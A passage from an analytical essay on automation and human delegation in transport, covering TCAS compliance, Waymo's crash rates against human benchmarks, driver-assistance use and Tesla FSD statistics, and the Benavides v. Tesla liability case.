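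*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) describes an experiment that gives some reason for caution. Having the autopilot execute the commands increased the share of runs in which the aircraft complied fully. But it greatly reduced the percentage of time the aircraft complied during crossing climbs, in which an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. One possible explanation is that pilots took over when they saw the autopilot heading towards the traffic, which looks like a mistake even when it is the right manoeuvre. Training also improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

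Automatic execution might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that TCAS commanded a climb, because they were already starting the descent the controller had asked for. With AP/FD TCAS, they would have had guidance marks for the climb as well as the spoken command, but would still have had to choose between the TCAS command and the controller's instruction.

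## Driverless taxis among human drivers

When two airliners come too close, both crews usually have TCAS, and the danger is that one of them won't follow it. When a driverless taxi meets another vehicle on a city street, usually only the taxi has a machine in control. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its passengers delegate completely, choosing only a destination, and the software drives, occasionally with information from a remote worker about a confusing scene. Almost everyone the taxis meet drives by hand, so Waymo's crash record comes close to measuring *x*, the coupling formula's rate of harm in mixed encounters.

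### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. These figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault and injuries to people outside the taxi.

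The 95% figure is based on much less evidence than the other two. The benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with serious injury or worse, and Waymo had about 3. Three more such crashes would have lowered the reduction to 90%. The any-injury figure is based on about 183 crashes, against 1,024 expected. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

### Building the human benchmark

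The benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If the researchers counted crashes, a taxi that also crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these drivers.

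Next they adjust for location, since the taxis spend much of their time in dense districts, where crashes are more common. Finally, they correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which US regulators estimate at 32% of all injury crashes. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still gives 82%, so the correction can't account for most of the result.

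Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared the taxis with human drivers in a different way. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To make the counts comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

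The two methods give very different absolute rates. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and 1.49 in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues. In San Francisco the rates differ more than fivefold, 6.71 against 1.27, partly because the IIHS study covered the whole urban area and did not weight it towards the streets the taxis use. But the IIHS filter also removes many of Waymo's own minor crashes, and the relative reduction in injury crashes is almost the same, at 82% by Waymo's method and 81% by the IIHS method. The relative figure is therefore much more trustworthy than either absolute rate.

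Empty taxis are a bigger problem for the injury figures. A human-driven car always has someone aboard who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 taxis in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using federal reports from all US operators of driverless cars. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of the driverless ones, and 44% of the driverless ones with a passenger aboard. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as the reduction in injuries. This is good evidence for the overall figure, but it doesn't establish how much safer a passenger is.

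The benchmark also describes the average driver, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive person who refuses to delegate can't assume that the 82% reduction would apply to her. Nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers alone, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is insurance data covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models. This makes it less likely that old cars explain the difference, but the comparison group still includes drunk drivers.

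### Which crashes remain

The overall reduction hides large differences between types of crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, sorted crashes into eleven groups, and Waymo now updates the comparison regularly. These are its main figures for crashes with any reported injury, through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
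|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes the benchmark predicts, but nearly half of those Waymo had. Without them, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 89%.

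Waymo's table does not separate crashes in which the taxi ran into someone from those in which someone ran into the taxi, but other evidence suggests that nearly all were of the second kind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that in the company's early testing, another vehicle struck the Waymo in 15 of 16 actual or simulated rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found the same in 13 of 15 two-vehicle cases. Across several operators, Jang found 0.12 crashes in which the automated car was the striking car for each crash in which it was struck, so it was the one struck about 89% of the time.

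Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the most recent count, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the taxi from behind in 48 of them, and no taxi hit another vehicle from behind. If the same shares hold for the 88 front-to-rear crashes, human drivers struck the Waymo from behind in between 76 and 88 of them.

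Much of this evidence comes from accounts written by the operators. Jang had a language model read such accounts, and it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. However, Jang's ratio is based on the points of contact, not the accounts. The airbag data also fit this evidence. In a rear-end collision, front airbags are more likely to deploy in the striking car, and Waymo's airbags deployed in only about 13 of the roughly 80 crashes in which any vehicle's airbags did.

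### Whether human driving sets a floor

A two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group are in each position equally often. Of the 169 front-to-rear crashes in the benchmark, the driver would be the striker in about 85 and be struck in about the same number. A taxi that never ran into anyone, but that other drivers hit exactly as often as they hit each other, would therefore have about 85 front-to-rear crashes, compared with Waymo's 88.

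On this estimate, Waymo has almost eliminated crashes in which its taxis hit the vehicle in front, but has hardly changed how often human drivers hit its taxis from behind. If human drivers were the strikers in 76 to 88 of the crashes, they hit Waymos at 90% to 104% of the rate at which they hit one another. The airbag figures are similar, with 34 front-to-rear crashes compared with 57 expected, or about 29 expected for a taxi that is hit but never hits another vehicle.

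Teoh and colleagues reported more favourable results. In their data, Waymo's rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower than the human rate, and its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower. But the second figure comes from 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so it is compatible with no difference from the human rate.

The estimate depends heavily on the correction for unreported injuries. If rear-end crashes didn't need that correction, the expected number of hits from behind would drop from 85 to 57, and human drivers would be hitting Waymos a third to a half more often than they hit each other. But the correction may well be too small, because a sore neck is easy to leave unreported, and the real human rate could be higher than the benchmark. Some taxis are also empty, with nobody aboard to get hurt, so an equal number of injury crashes could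 mean a larger number of collisions.

Waymo's intersection record suggests that driverless taxis can avoid crashes that other people's mistakes would otherwise cause. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes, compared with 404 expected. If each of the two drivers is equally likely to cause such a crash, a taxi that made no mistakes but did nothing about other people's would still have had about 200. Waymo must therefore also have avoided more than nine in ten of the crashes that others would have started, assuming that people drive no more carefully around its taxis. The company found something similar when it simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

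The difference probably arises because a taxi approaching a junction can slow down for a driver who is about to run a red light, but a taxi waiting in a queue has nowhere to go when the driver behind doesn't stop.

Human driving limits how far Waymo can reduce some crashes, and Waymo is now close to that limit. In 72 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, someone else ran into the taxi. If that share holds for all 183 injury crashes, eliminating all the crashes in which no one else ran into the taxi would improve the overall reduction only from about 82% to about 84%. Any larger gain would require the taxis to avoid even more of other people's mistakes, or other people to make fewer.

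### Traffic with more automated cars

Waymo's results come from roads with hardly any automated cars. In the places and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers covered 222 billion miles and the driverless taxis 50 million, or about 0.02% of the total. At that share, mixed encounters appear to be much safer than purely human ones, which in the coupling formula rules out an early rise in total risk. But *x* could change as automated cars become common, and no city has crash data from a road where half the cars are automated.

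Simulations are one substitute, and some do show a rise in collision risk. Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Effect of Emerging Vehicle Technologies on Longitudinal Traffic Safety*, simulated cars following one another in a lane. Some had cooperative cruise control, in which the car ahead transmits its acceleration so that the car behind can react at once. As the share of these connected cars grew, the risk of collision rose and then fell, peaking in the middle stage of adoption.

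A likely reason is that a connected car behind a human driver receives no signal and must rely on its own sensors. If connected cars make up a share *p* of traffic and line up at random, this happens in *p*(1 − *p*) of all pairs of successive cars: 9% when *p* is 0.1, 25% when it is 0.5, and 9% when it is 0.9. Risk will rise and fall in the same way if these pairs are dangerous enough. Grouping the connected cars into platoons, which leaves fewer such pairs, lowered the risk in the simulation. Dong and colleagues measured simulated collision risk, not crashes, and they modelled cruise control, which does much less than a driverless taxi.

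People may also drive differently when they know the car in front will always give way. *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles’ Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, a report for the US Department of Transportation by Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024), raised this possibility without measuring it, and concluded that safety in mixed traffic is hard to predict even with elaborate simulators. A Penn State study, *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), tested it with 36 people in a driving simulator. The participants turned left and changed lanes in traffic where 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the other cars were automated and drove defensively.

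When more of the surrounding cars were automated, aggressive drivers took more advantage of them both when turning and when changing lanes. Moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers' behaviour did not change significantly. The study measured how often people turned without yielding and how much distance they kept from other vehicles, which are signs of danger, not crashes. With 36 people divided among three driving styles, it could easily have missed a modest effect among the defensive drivers. It also used a simulator, so the risk of a real collision did not deter anyone.

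Jang found that between 2021 and 2024, the share of crashes in which one car turned left across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, although part of this result depends on how a language model classified the crash reports. If human drivers were already exploiting automated cars in this way, these crashes should have been unusually common. But automated cars were still rare then, so people had little chance to learn how they behave. If they made up 50% or 75% of traffic, everyone would meet them on every trip.

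Automation can also make human driving safer. In an experiment that Stern and colleagues published in 2018, more than 20 cars drove around a circular track. With only human drivers, stop-and-go waves soon formed, in which each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead until somebody has to stop. One automated car, controlled to hold a steadier speed, damped the waves for everyone. The experiment measured speed, braking and fuel use but not crashes, so it shows only that there were fewer occasions for a rear-end crash. The track had no junctions or lane changes, but the result shows that automating under 5% of cars can benefit drivers who refuse to delegate.

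None of these studies includes a fault that affects many cars at once. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. When a person stalls in traffic, the cars around her keep moving, but a software fault could stop a tenth of a city's traffic in the same minute. The risk from this kind of failure therefore grows with adoption, even if every encounter becomes safer.

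### Do human drivers misjudge the machines?

Human drivers may hit Waymo taxis from behind because they follow too closely and look away from the road, as they do behind any car. If so, human drivers are limiting how much automation can improve safety. But the taxis may also brake or stop where a person wouldn't, which surprises the driver behind. In that case the taxis cause some of the remaining risk, even when the police would blame the human driver.

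The circumstances of the collisions help to separate these explanations. Of the 48 hits from behind that Understanding AI counted, 24 happened while the taxi was stopped at a stop sign or a light, and in another a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles. A Waymo waiting at a red light looks much like any other waiting car, so it is hard to see how its software could have misled anyone. (Stop signs are less clear, since many people roll through them and may not expect a full stop.) In the other 23 cases, the taxi was moving in 13, yielding to someone in 6, and picking up or dropping off a passenger in 4. Surprise could therefore explain about half of the hits at most, and it probably explains far fewer, because human drivers also get hit while yielding or slowing down.

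Jang considered whether abrupt braking could be inflating the number of times automated cars get struck. In rear-end crashes, automated cars were stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang concluded that the data show no sign of such a bias. But a lower stationary share does not rule out abrupt braking, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is often still moving when the car behind reaches it.

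In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time and the human-driven car 6%. The automated cars may have detected the danger and stopped, or they may have been standing where other drivers did not expect a stopped car, but the crash records do not show which.

Individual cases show that surprise causes some crashes. One taxi stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another driver ran into the taxi. Another taxi was hit after it braked for a dog in Phoenix. In October 2025, a routing error sent a taxi that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.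 Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

That crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison, which includes only collisions where something touched the taxi. The rule is fair in one sense, because police records also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being part of it. But it could favour Waymo, because nearly all of its mistakes in the cases Understanding AI reviewed came from excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A safety case for a system like this should count the crashes that happen around it as well as those it is in.

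The evidence points more towards ordinary human inattention than towards confusing behaviour by driverless taxis, at least for rear-end crashes on today's roads. Waymo can surprise other drivers less often by choosing better places to stop and braking less often for things that aren't there, but it can do little about a driver who doesn't notice a red light.

Drivers can reduce their risk of rear-ending a taxi without delegating the whole task of driving. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to react, makes that car about half as likely to rear-end another. If none of the cars that hit the taxis had this feature, fitting it to all of them would have prevented roughly 40 of the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes. Some surely had it already, so the actual number prevented would be smaller.

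## Drivers who switch off or take over driver assistance

Automatic emergency braking acts for only a second or two at a time. Other kinds of driver assistance do much more of the driving, but the driver remains responsible for the car and chooses from minute to minute whether to delegate. The same person may delegate on the motorway, take over at the exit, and switch the system off permanently after a scare.

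### How drivers override each system

Lane departure warning alerts a driver whose car is leaving its lane without a turn signal. Lane departure prevention also steers the car back or lightly brakes the wheels on one side. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows to keep a gap behind the car in front. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does all of this and also changes lanes, responds to traffic lights and makes turns, while the driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary. Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

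Details vary between cars, but the driver's controls usually have these effects:

| System | Steering | Braking | Pressing the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure prevention | Overpowers the correction | Slows the car and leaves the system on | Speeds the car up and leaves the system on |
| Adaptive cruise control | Has no effect on it | Cancels it until the driver turns it back on | Speeds the car up until the driver lets go |
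| Tesla's FSD | Ends it | Ends it | Speeds the car up while FSD keeps steering |

A driver who presses the accelerator with FSD on takes over control of the speed but not the steering, as the driver in the Benavides crash did with an older Tesla system.

### How many drivers leave lane systems on

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) of IIHS, in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, recorded the settings of 2,384 cars that customers brought to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. They looked only at systems that stay off once a driver switches them off. Lane systems were on in 87% of the cars, up from 51% in a similar study in 2016.

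| Brand (number of cars) | Main lane alert | Warning or steering on | Steering on, where fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda (718) | Driver chooses vibration or sound | 99% | 97% |
| Volvo (724) | Vibration | 93% | 89% |
| Ford (325) | Vibration | 78% | 35% |
| Honda (374) | Vibration | 75% | 56% |
| Hyundai (202) | Sound | 63% | 58% |
| Kia (41) | Sound | 56% | 46% |

Mazda and Volvo made up 60% of the sample, and the rate for the other four brands combined was only 73%. The area is also richer and more urban than most of the United States. But use rose at Ford, Honda and Volvo individually, so the mix of brands visited does not fully explain the change since 2016.

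The Ford figures show that "on" is too vague for a safety case. Many Ford drivers kept the warning but declined the steering assistance, so a manufacturer that assumed every active system could steer the car back would overstate that protection by more than a factor of two.

Drivers say they switch off warning systems mainly because the systems are annoying. In an early study of Hondas, only a third had lane departure warning on, while all but one had forward collision warning on, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. Many people change lanes without signalling, and every such change sets off an alert that they consider false. ITS International adds that cameras can misread shifted lane markings at roadworks, and that the Hondas in the study had a simple off button near the instrument panel.

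Drivers also leave lane systems on more often when the systems are harder to switch off. Cox and colleagues found them on in 93% of cars where drivers had to use a settings menu to switch them off, compared with 81% of cars with a button. After the researchers adjusted for brand and other factors, the menu systems were still 15% more likely to be on.

Drivers also seem to notice how well a system works. Reagan, Cicchino and Montalbano (2018), in *Exploring Relationships Between Observed Activation Rates and Functional Attributes*, had a test driver let cars from four manufacturers drift out of their lanes. The systems that owners used most, those in Volvos and Chevrolets, steered earlier and more often kept the car from crossing the line by more than 35 centimetres. If drivers mostly refuse the weaker systems, refusal reduces safety less than the switch-off rate suggests. But the study compared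 only four brands, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### People who would not ride in a self-driving car

Many more people are unwilling to use fully self-driving cars than switch off lane systems. In a January 2025 survey of more than 1,000 US drivers by the American motoring organisation AAA, 61% feared riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier (F&I Magazine, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). Only 13% would trust one, up from 9% (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

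The longer trend is less favourable. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on annual surveys of drivers at least somewhat familiar with vehicle automation. Over the period, these drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars. But they increasingly trusted and preferred partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises.

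People who refuse a robotaxi may therefore be happy to buy a car with supervised automation. Its manufacturer should expect that some customers chose it because they can take over, and that they will probably do so often.

### Why crash rates "with the system on" mislead

In 2026 Tesla's safety page reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reproduces a figure of one per 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. By these figures, Teslas with FSD on went about eight times as far per major collision as the average US driver, but only about 2.4 times as far as the Teslas driven by hand.

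Much of the eightfold figure comes from the choice of baseline. The average US car is much older than the average Tesla and lacks many of its safety features. Tesla also counts its own major collisions as those in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but bases its national figure on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Senators Markey and Blumenthal raised both objections in a letter to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

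Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes those two problems, but drivers still choose where to use FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, contains enough detail to estimate the effect of that choice. In North America in 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. Those manually driven cars had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.00 on local access roads. A driver who uses FSD mainly on highways will therefore have a good record with it even if the software doesn't make driving safer.

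FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles. The table shows how many each baseline would predict over the same distance.

| Baseline | Expected major collisions | Apparent reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Average US driver, one per 660,000 miles | About 2,900 | 87% |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 969 | 61% |
| The same Teslas, with FSD's mix of road types | 752 | 49% |

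The last row applies the manual collision rate for each road type to the miles that FSD drove on that type. Road type alone accounts for 217 (37%) of the 587 collisions that FSD seems to prevent in the second row.

Selection may still explain much of the remaining 49%. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are not causal estimates. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Koopman points to reports that FSD turns itself off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. The driving in glare then counts as manual, while FSD's record includes the clear road before it. Owners who pay for FSD may also be more careful drivers than those who don't.

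Selection could explain the whole difference only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same type of road, for reasons unrelated to the software. Before these figures by road type were available, Koopman thought a fair comparison might show FSD to be more dangerous. The newer data makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Tesla's lane-change figures suggest that FSD and manual drivers can face very different situations. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million, a 99% lower rate for FSD. Yet its rate of major collisions on highways was only 45% lower. One possible reason for the gap is that manual lane changes include last-second swerves around something in the road.

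Selection can also make a system look worse over time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an investor newsletter, presents falling miles per collision as a decline in safety. It also reports that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. At the 2025 collision rates for each type of road, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% with no change in the software.

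Researchers can avoid the problem of modes by comparing cars that have a system with cars that don't. Studies of this kind that Cox and colleagues cite found that lane departure warning reduced the relevant crashes by 3% to 11% across all cars that had it, including those whose drivers had it off. If about half of those drivers had it on, and they were otherwise like the rest, the reduction while it was on would be roughly 6% to 22%.

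Comparing cars with and without driver assistance has its own problems. *Development of Safety Performance Function Based on Vehicle Automation Levels* (Kidando, Kitali and Ngereza, 2026) reports 54% fewer rear-end crashes for equipped cars on Ohio interstates. The study compared crash counts on stretches of road, and equipped cars were a minority of the traffic, so part of the difference may be that there were fewer of them to crash. Offering free FSD to a random selection of owners who don't have it would give much more convincing evidence.

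### Who gets the crash after a takeover

Suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits the barrier two seconds later. It would be absurd to count this as a manual crash just because the driver was in control at impact. Tesla therefore assigns a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, whether the driver took over or FSD disengaged by itself.

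NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. A 30-second window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with FSD, such as one a driver causes alone after leaving a motorway, while a five-second window will miss some that began with an FSD mistake.

Koopman and the two senators criticise the five-second rule, and Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than that to respond to an unexpected danger. This objection is strongest when FSD switches itself off, because the five seconds start while the driver is still working out what is happening. It is weaker when the driver ends FSD by braking or steering, because the slow reaction then happens while FSD is still on, and a crash soon after the takeover still counts against the system.

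The time-window rule alone probably doesn't account for the 49% reduction. A longer window would cancel the reduction only if it moved about 350 major collisions from the manual record to FSD's, nearly as many as the 382 already in FSD's record. Tesla could easily settle the question by publishing the number of collisions in each second after FSD ends.

Tesla never receives data on some collisions because the impact destroys the equipment that would have sent it. This makes FSD look safer in comparisons with the national average. It should matter less when FSD is compared with manually driven Teslas, which lose data in the same way.

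### How long takeovers take, and how many are needed

The time drivers take to resume control varies widely. In a simulator experiment that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers who were asked to take over without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task.

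These takeover times mostly come from experiments in which the car asks the driver to take over. A driver supervising FSD often has to notice the problem herself, so there is no request from which to measure her response time. Even with her hands on the wheel, she may not have understood the traffic around her.

Unnecessary takeovers are harder to study, because once the driver takes over, no one can see what the car would have done. Some takeovers are clearly needed. Former Tesla workers who labelled video for the company described FSD failing to avoid a construction zone and nearly hitting children, according to the senators' letter. But very few takeovers seem to prevent a major collision. Suppose drivers take over once every 100 miles, and that without them FSD would have 100 times as many major collisions as it does now, or about 100 every five million miles. Drivers would take over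 50,000 times in that distance, so at most one takeover in 500 would prevent a major collision.

Many of the other takeovers would prevent a scrape, a wrong turn or an angry driver behind, and the habit of intervening may keep people alert. An unnecessary takeover still adds risk if the driver brakes suddenly in front of someone or keeps driving by hand on a stretch that FSD would have handled better.

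Tesla reports that drivers are taking over less often and that collision rates on non-highway roads are falling, which it treats as a sign that the system is improving. That may well be true, but drivers would also take over less often if they had stopped paying attention. The collision rate reflects the car and driver together, so it can't be applied to a driver who is asleep or drunk. Koopman notes many anecdotal reports of people using FSD to get home after drinking.

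### What a design that people leave on gives up

Speed warnings show the trade-off most clearly. In the cars that Cox and colleagues examined, visual warnings were on in 70% of those that had them, but audible warnings in only 14%. A flashing icon is easy to ignore or miss. Audible warnings reduce speeding, and by one estimate their widespread use would cut fatal crashes by about 5%.

In an earlier survey, more than 60% of drivers said they would be open to leaving an audible warning on. Default settings partly explain the gap between that figure and 14%. Mazda's 2017 manual for one model lists the warning's factory setting as "off", and only 2% of the Mazdas had the sound on.

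Manufacturers can make a speeding alert more acceptable to drivers by setting it to sound at a higher speed. About 80% of drivers said they would accept an alert at 10 miles per hour over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at one or two over. If people behaved as they said, the earlier alert would need to prevent about 2.7 times as much harm per user to do as much good overall. The later alert loses the most safety benefit where people are walking. On a 25-mile-per-hour street it doesn't sound until 35, when a pedestrian who is hit is much more likely to die than at 25. Cox and colleagues suggest using a percentage instead. An alert at 11% over the limit would sound at about 28 on that street and about 78 on a 70-mile-per-hour road.

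European rules try to make speed warnings acceptable to drivers while keeping them effective. The car can begin with a visual warning and add sound only if the driver doesn't slow down. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on at the next start, so a driver who hates the sound has to switch it off again for every trip.

A later lane warning would produce fewer false alarms but leave less time to correct a drift. Better lane systems don't always involve this tradeoff, since the ones that steered earlier were also the ones drivers left on.

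Tesla argues that some European rules make FSD less comfortable and so discourage people from using a system that improves safety. It wants regulators to exempt FSD from those rules. With the exemptions, FSD could omit reminders to hold the wheel as long as a camera can monitor the driver. It could also start a lane change just after a distraction warning, and exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. As evidence on attention, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes followed a warning to the driver within seven seconds, though that is still about 13 million lane changes.

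ETSC objects that no independent research shows a safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. EU member states may vote on approval on 15 December 2026. Dropping the reminders makes sense only if the extra use prevents more crashes than the lost supervision causes, and Tesla's comparison of FSD with manual driving can't establish the size of either effect.

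## Who is liable when driver and car share control

If a car hits someone while its driver is controlling the speed and its software is steering, a court has to divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. A federal jury in Miami did this in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Britain has passed a law to avoid this by making either the person or the company responsible at any given moment.

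### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, from his office about 100 miles away. His Tesla Model S had Autopilot, which combined adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road with a stop sign at the end.

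On a road of this kind, the cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), this suspended that limit but left some of Autopilot's functions on, and the car continued to steer. A dashboard alert warned that the cruise control would not brake.

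About 66 seconds later, McGee was reaching down for his dropped phone when the car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at that speed, if he had been looking.

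McGee had Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of his driving time, according to the car's logs. In three months he had ignored its attention warnings often enough to be locked out 23 times, including once on this trip. But he could end a lockout by putting the car in park and back into drive, and on average he had Autopilot on again within two and a half minutes.

### What each side argued

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot had three design defects. Tesla (2025) answered each of them in a motion after the trial.

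| Alleged defect | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | The car could tell what kind of road it was on, and Cadillac already confined its own system to suitable roads | More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and only that Cadillac, which allowed hands-free driving, had such a limit |
| Autopilot monitored drivers poorly | A week's suspension after each lockout would have kept McGee off Autopilot or made him pay attention | Most manufacturers relied on sensing hands on the wheel, and McGee's were on it for the last 20 seconds |
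| The car neither warned nor braked | It had detected the Tahoe and the end of the road | Emergency braking in 2019 dealt only with vehicles ahead in the same lane, and a wider scope would have caused false alarms |

Tesla's reply is strongest on braking, since the plaintiffs named no car from 2019 that would have stopped. It is weakest on letting Autosteer run on Card Sound Road, because Tesla's software already recognised that road as one where it should limit the car to 45 miles per hour and could presumably have kept Autosteer off there too.

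Tesla also argued that the override made McGee the sole cause of the crash, because no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that he had overridden only the speed. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged when a driver pressed the pedal up to 20%, and that McGee never pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking.

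The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that drivers without it run the same stop sign. They argued that he would probably have been more attentive if he had been steering. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this was enough to go to a jury, because an injury can have several causes under Florida law. McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid a collision, but also that he knew stopping at stop signs was his job. These statements are compatible, because a driver can know he is responsible for stopping and still come to rely on the car.

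The suspension argument is harder to assess. Tesla objected that earlier suspensions would have changed the timing of later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom answered that McGee would either have driven more carefully to avoid suspensions or have kept getting suspended. Her reasoning is sound, and Tesla later adopted a one-week suspension. But a suspension forces someone who relies heavily on Autopilot to drive manually, so it helps only if he is safer driving manually. That is plausible but unproven for McGee, who took phone calls at 62 miles per hour in the dark.

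### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, made up of $70 million for Angulo and, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes, $59 million for Benavides's parents. Tesla's share was about $43 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum, and the judgment does not require Tesla to pay his share.

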